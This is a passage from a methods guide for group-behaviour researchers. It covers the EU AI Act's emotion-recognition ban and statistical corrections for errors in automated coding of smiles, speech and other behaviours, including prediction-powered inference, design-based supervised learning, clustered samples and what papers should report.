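The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, reflects similar doubts. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 justifies the ban partly on the grounds that expressions vary considerably across cultures and situations, and even within one individual. It lists the systems' main shortcomings as "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability", three weaknesses that Barrett and colleagues' review lists in the same order. It adds that employers and schools hold power over the people they would be monitoring, who could be treated unfairly as a result.

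The Act separates movements from meanings much as the validity view does. Its definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and gestures, so a program that judges sentiment from a written transcript falls outside the ban. Recital 18 also excludes detecting obvious expressions and movements, such as a smile, a frown or a raised voice, unless someone uses them to infer emotion. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025, a school may use eye-tracking software in an online exam to see where a student is looking, but may not use a system that infers students' attention and interest from their faces.

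The Act's research exemption is narrower than social scientists might assume. Article 2 exempts AI systems built and put into service solely for scientific research. Recital 25 adds that any other AI system remains subject to the Act even when researchers use it. A university team that trains its own emotion classifier purely for a study of meetings should therefore fall outside the Act. A team that runs a general commercial emotion-recognition product on recordings of a company's staff may not be exempt, and nor may the company if it later uses the scores to manage those staff. Coding only the smiles, frowns and speaking times avoids the ban in either case.

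## Correcting results with a hand-coded sample

Coding only smiles, frowns and speaking time avoids guessing at emotions, but the software may still detect those behaviours better in some people than in others. The usual remedy is a validation sample, a random subset of the study's recordings that people also code by hand. The researcher compares the two sets of codes to see how the software errs with these participants, rooms and microphones, then uses those errors to adjust the results for all the recordings.

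### The correction formula

For an average, such as the share of clips in which people smile, the adjustment is:

estimate = average machine code over all clips + average of (hand code − machine code) over the hand-coded clips

Suppose the members of a group smile in 30 per cent of clips, and the software detects their smiles with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. The software codes 2,000 clips, and both it and human coders code another 200. As shown earlier, with these error rates the software reports smiles in 24.5 per cent of clips on average. In a typical validation sample of 200, the human coders find 60 smiles. The software catches 42 of these and reports seven that did not happen, for a total of 49. The human coders' rate is therefore 5.5 percentage points higher than the software's, and adding this difference to the software's 24.5 per cent for the 2,000 clips gives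 30 per cent.

Real samples vary around these figures. The standard error, roughly how far chance typically moves an estimate from the truth, is

√[variance of (hand code − machine code) / 200 + variance of machine codes / 2,000] = √(0.122 / 200 + 0.185 / 2,000)

or about 2.7 points. The 200 hand codes alone would also centre on 30 per cent, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the 2,000 machine codes add about as much precision as 100 more hand codes would. These figures assume that the clips are independent of each other, which clips of the same person are not.

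Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians published this formula in 1976. Computer scientists led by Angelopoulos reintroduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. If the hand-coded clips are a random sample, the estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the software is.

Bad software can still make the estimate less precise than one based on the hand codes alone, particularly for rare behaviour. Most of the nods reported by the detector described earlier were false, and correcting for them adds more noise than the extra clips remove. A later version of the method, called PPI++, therefore multiplies the machine codes by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, which is smaller when the machine codes follow the hand codes less closely. The table gives standard errors in percentage points, again with 200 hand-coded clips and 2,000 others.

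| Behaviour | Hand codes alone | Full correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, 30% of clips | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Nods, 5% of movements | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

Even the weighted version can make results worse in very small samples, because the researcher has to estimate the weight. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for normally distributed data, the machine codes help only if their correlation with the hand codes exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of hand codes. The threshold is 0.07 for 200 hand codes and 0.33 for 11.

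### A separate correction for each group

Applying a single correction to everyone does not make a comparison between groups fair. In the earlier example, groups A and B both smile in 30 per cent of clips, but the software records 30.5 per cent for A and 24.5 per cent for B. If the validation sample has equal numbers of clips from each group, the average correction is 2.5 points, which gives 33 per cent for A and 27 per cent for B and leaves the false gap of 6 points unchanged. Mozer proves that coding more clips by hand does not shrink the gap, because the researcher adds the same amount to both groups and it cancels out in the subtraction.

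Correcting each group with its own hand codes solves the problem. Group A's rate then falls by 0.5 points and group B's rises by 5.5, so both come to 30 per cent. But this method needs many more hand codes. With 100 hand-coded clips and 1,000 clips coded only by machine in each group, the standard error of the difference is 4.8 points, so the study could easily miss a real gap of 6 points. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 470 hand-coded clips from each group, even with unlimited machine codes.

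Shares of speaking time need a separate correction for each person. If four people each speak for 10 minutes and the software misses two minutes of one person's speech but times the others correctly, a single correction based on the average error adds half a minute to everybody. The undercounted person's share rises from 21.1 to 21.3 per cent, when it should be 25.

### Methods for regressions

In a regression, the software's codes can be the outcome or a suspected cause. In a study of whether people who smile more get better ratings from their colleagues, for example, the codes for smiling would be the suspected cause.

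Fong and Tyler use regression calibration for cases where the software measures a cause. They randomly split the hand-coded data, train the classifier on one part, and use the other to learn how its predictions relate to the true codes. They then replace each prediction with the best estimate of the true code, run the regression, and combine the result with one from the hand-coded data alone. The method requires that the software's codes add no information about the outcome beyond the true codes and the other variables. It fails if, for example, the software misses the smiles of people in glasses and colleagues rate people in glasses as more competent. Fong and Tyler recommend using the hand codes alone when it is doubtful that the requirement is met.

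Multiple imputation treats the true codes of the remaining clips as missing data. The researcher fills them in several times with plausible values, runs the regression on each completed dataset and pools the results. The ratings can help predict the missing codes, so the method can handle errors related to the outcome. But the version TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested assumes the variables follow a joint bell curve, which yes-or-no codes never do.

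TeBlunthuis and colleagues' method, maximum likelihood adjustment, includes each clip that nobody coded by hand as both a smile and a non-smile, weighted by the chance of each. When the software reports no smile, the chance that the person did smile is about 12 per cent for a member of group B and about 4 per cent for a member of group A. The method estimates the error rates and the regression together. The researcher must describe the error pattern correctly, because leaving out a variable that affects the errors, such as group, can bias the result.

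Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each clip an adjusted code. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, set out the formula. For a hand-coded clip it is

adjusted code = best guess + (hand code − best guess) / probability that the clip was chosen for hand coding

Clips that people did not code keep the best guess, which a model makes from the software's code and the other variables. Suppose people code one clip in ten, and a clip of someone smiling, which a person would code as 1, has a best guess of 0.2. If that clip is hand-coded, its adjusted code is 0.2 + (1 − 0.2) / 0.1 = 8.2. This value makes no sense for one clip, but nine in ten clips like it keep 0.2, so together they average 1. The researcher then uses the adjusted codes as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

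Prediction-powered inference also works for regressions. The researcher fits the regression to the machine codes, then adjusts it by the average difference between hand and machine codes in the validation sample.

Regression calibration, multiple imputation and maximum likelihood adjustment depend on assumptions about the software's errors that are hard to verify. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference require no assumptions about the errors, only that the researcher knows the probability of choosing each clip for hand coding. These two methods are the safer default because the researcher controls how the sample is drawn.

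### The simulations and a test for uneven errors

TeBlunthuis and colleagues generated datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 cases, with hand codes for 100 to 400 of them, and used classifiers that were right only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. The table shows whether each method's estimates centred on the true effect. "Related errors" are errors that are related to the outcome when the software measures a cause, or related to a cause when the software measures the outcome.

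| Method | Cause, random errors | Cause, related errors | Outcome, random errors | Outcome, related errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | No, wrong sign | No | No |
| Regression calibration | Yes | No | Not designed for this | Not designed for this |
| Multiple imputation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Published error rates only | No | No | Nearly | No |
| Maximum likelihood adjustment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
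| Hand codes alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The method in the row for published error rates uses accuracy figures for the classifier instead of hand coding, but these figures do not show whether the errors are related to the variables in the study. Maximum likelihood adjustment was correct in all four situations, but when errors in the outcome were related to other variables, it did much better than the hand codes alone only in large datasets. Its success is partly due to the design of the main simulations, in which the researchers knew what kind of errors they had created. The researchers did not test design-based supervised learning or prediction-powered inference.

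They also recommend checking whether errors are uneven before choosing a method. When the software measures the outcome, the researcher uses the validation sample to predict the machine code from the hand code alone, then fits a second model that adds group and the other explanatory variables. If the second model fits significantly better, the errors are related to those variables.

When the validation sample is small, a non-significant result from this test is weak evidence that the software is equally accurate for both groups. Suppose the software's sensitivity to smiles is 0.90 for group A and 0.70 for group B, and the sample contains 30 smiles from each group. A standard test would detect this difference only about half the time. Correcting each group separately is better, whatever the test shows.

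### Evaluations on real data

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 language models to repeat 37 text-coding tasks from 21 published studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting codes. The larger models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses and the smallest models for about half. Stronger models have appeared since, but a model's accuracy explained little of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion. That risk was highest when the true result was close to the threshold of statistical significance, where error rates approached 70 per cent.

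Correction methods, including design-based supervised learning, brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points, partly because corrected results have wider, more accurate margins of error. Using only 100 hand codes gave false positives in about 10 per cent of cases, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when the researchers mixed hand and machine codes without correction. Even after correction, a study with a small hand-coded sample has less power to detect real effects than one with a large sample.

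Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two design-based methods on four collections of text. On average, both methods came closer than the expert codes alone to the result of having experts code every text. Design-based supervised learning usually had the smaller error of the two, but on a collection about misinformation it did worse than the expert codes alone, and the researchers could not explain why. One possible cause is that the method gives a few clips very large adjusted values, like the 8.2 above. They used at least 200 expert codes because both methods became unstable with fewer.

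Researchers can get more precise corrected estimates from the same hand codes by keeping the classifier's probabilities. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that the precision of the corrected regression depends on whether it uses a language model's full probabilities or only its most likely label. If a classifier puts the chance of a smile at 45 per cent in one clip and 5 per cent in another, the most likely label for both is "no smile", and the difference between the clips is lost.

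Researchers still rarely use these methods. In TeBlunthuis and colleagues' review, only one study had corrected for errors. Of the studies reviewed, 44 per cent used the classifier's codes as explanatory variables and 40 per cent used them as outcomes. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 about coding text with language models. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, 48 did not address validation. Only four of the 93 mentioned that coding errors could lead to false conclusions.

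### Many clips, few people

Clips of the same person resemble each other, and so do the software's errors on them. In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, Broska and Howes (2026) tested how this affects the correction, using Japanese television news. People had already checked 67,062 frames from 2,266 broadcasts for politicians' faces. Broska and Howes treated only some of these frames as hand-coded and estimated the share of time the prime minister was on screen, which was actually 10.9 per cent.

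The face recognition software missed 18 per cent of the appearances. Without correction, 95 per cent confidence intervals, which should contain the true figure 95 times in 100, contained it only about 20 times. With standard prediction-powered inference, which treats every frame as independent, they contained it 25 to 54 times. With Broska and Howes's version, which treats the broadcast as the unit, they contained it 93 to 95 times in every setting but one. When people coded 5 per cent of the broadcasts in full and none of the rest, the intervals contained the true figure 88 times.

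That design had about 113 hand-coded broadcasts, while many group studies have only 30 meetings. The shortfall might be smaller for meetings, because they vary less in length than these excerpts, which ran from 3 to 438 frames. But Broska and Howes don't yet have an adjustment for small samples, so a researcher with 30 meetings should treat the intervals as too narrow.

Spreading the hand coding over more people makes it more useful. In the news data, the software's errors on two frames from the same broadcast had a correlation of 0.50. If errors on clips of one person are as closely related, 200 hand-coded clips from group B are worth:

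| Hand-coded clips | Equivalent in independent clips | Standard error of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 from each of 10 people | 19 | 8.0 points |
| 2 from each of 100 people | 133 | 3.0 points |
| 1 from each of 200 people | 200 | 2.5 points |

When Broska and Howes spread the hand codes over all the broadcasts, adding the software's codes reduced the error by 17 per cent at most, and by no more than 5 per cent once people had coded over 5 per cent of the frames. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from which broadcasts were in the sample. A study of 30 meetings is similar, so a few hand-coded clips of every participant may answer the question nearly as well as software and correction combined. This supports TeBlunthuis and colleagues' advice to try hand coding first.

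Hand-coding can't make up for having too few people from a minority group in a study. Mozer distinguishes between describing the people in a study and drawing conclusions about a wider population. If a study includes five older participants, coding enough of their clips by hand will describe those five accurately. But if smiling rates among older people have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of five has a standard error of about 4.5 points as an estimate for older people in general, even with perfect coding. Only recording more older people would reduce that error.

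### When the hand codes are biased

Correction moves the results towards the human coders' judgements, including any bias they share. The two coders described earlier agreed perfectly but overstated one group's anger, so an estimate corrected with their codes would overstate it by the same amount.

Chew and Williams offer a partial solution for studies in which ordinary coders label the validation sample and an expert reviews some of their labels. Their method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct for the software's errors. The expert can concentrate on clips where the coders disagree, but must also review some where they agree, since coders with the same prejudice will agree on the wrong label. In simulations where the ordinary coders' labels were informative, the method had 10 to 17 per cent less error than using the expert's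 labels alone. Those simulations had 50,000 cases, 5,000 of them in the validation sample, so the gain in a study of a few hundred clips is uncertain. The method also treats the expert as correct, but the expert may share the coders' bias on a code such as anger.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* proposes comparing several imperfect measures instead of using correct labels. Any such method needs some assumption about how the measures' errors are related, and that assumption can be wrong. Gautheron and colleagues' two speech programs, for example, gave the same wrong figure for how siblings affect what children hear.

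### Sequences of behaviour

Researchers who study groups often examine sequences of behaviour, such as whether complaints lead to more complaints or who smiles back at whom. They seem to have no standard correction for measures of these sequences.

Gautheron and colleagues used about 28 hours of hand-coded audio to estimate how often each of two programs misses a speaker or mistakes one for another, and built those error rates into a statistical model of family speech. With this correction, agreement between the programs' counts of women's speech and estimates from hand coding rose from 0.15 to 0.85 for one program and from 0.02 to 0.81 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

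However, the model corrects only totals for a whole recording and can't be used to work out who spoke when. Correcting a sequence would require the probability that the software turns any true sequence into any other, and ten utterances by four types of speaker have more than a million possible sequences (4¹⁰). The programs also distort timing. One imposes a minimum length on each utterance and cannot handle overlapping speech, and the other produces too many utterances whose length is a multiple of a quarter of a second.

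Some questions about sequences can be reduced to one code per clip. For example, coders can watch 10-second clips and mark whether one person smiled and another smiled back. The software's output can be converted to the same yes-or-no code, so the ordinary formula applies. The researcher has to draw the clips from the whole recording, because a sample of moments when the software detected the first smile would leave out every exchange in which it missed that smile.

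For longer patterns, Gautheron and colleagues suggest simulating meetings in which nobody responds to anybody else, adding errors at the rates found in the validation sample, and running the planned analysis. If the pattern appears as strongly in the simulated data as in the real data, classifier error could explain the finding.

### Drawing the sample

The researcher should first choose people, including some from every group that the study compares, and then choose clips of each person. For example, 30 one-hour meetings of five people each might include five participants over 60 among the 150. Two random 10-second clips of each younger participant and 20 of each older one make 390 clips, or 65 minutes of video. Each hour contains 360 such clips, so a younger person's hand-coded clip represents 180 clips and an older person's represents 18. The researcher has to weight the clips by these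 numbers when estimating an average for everyone.

If people interrupt in only 2 per cent of clips, a random sample of 200 clips will contain about four interruptions, too few to estimate how many the software misses. With design-based supervised learning, the researcher can send coders more of the clips in which the software reported an interruption, as long as every clip has a known chance of selection. Broska and Howes's formulas do not cover samples chosen this way, so there is not yet a fully suitable method for studying rare behaviour in a few meetings.

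Several habits can ruin a well-drawn sample:

- Coders skip clips that are dark or inaudible. Song and colleagues show that when the missing codes depend on what the coders would have seen, every method gives a biased answer, including the hand codes alone.
- The researcher leaves out clips in which the software found no face. Those clips belong in the sample, with the machine code the study would give them, because the missing faces are part of the error.
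- The researcher trains the classifier on the validation sample. Its errors there will look too small, and the margins of error will be too narrow. Rewording a language model's instructions until its answers match the hand codes has the same effect. Separate data avoids this, as does training on some people and correcting with others in rotation.
- The software changes partway through. Mozer warns that companies often update language models without notice, so the version that coded the validation sample may not be the one that coded the rest.

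### What a paper should report

TeBlunthuis and colleagues want researchers to publish both the corrected and uncorrected results, along with details of the hand coding, the classifier and the correction method. For group research, a paper should give the number of people, meetings and clips in the validation sample, both in total and for each group compared. It should also report how the researchers chose the clips, who coded them and whether the coders could see the software's output.

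Counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms for each group are more useful than one accuracy figure, because other researchers can use them to redo the correction.

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers using language models choose the model and instructions before the analysis, register that choice publicly, and report every combination they try. They found that a researcher could produce a false significant result for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where there was no real effect, by picking among their models and a few rewordings of the instructions.

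Finally, researchers should report the corrected result beside the result from the hand codes alone. For a simple average, the two differ only to the extent that the software's average code for the hand-coded clips differs from its average for the remaining clips. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the hand-coded clips are probably not a fair sample of the recordings, and the researchers should find out why before relying on either result.
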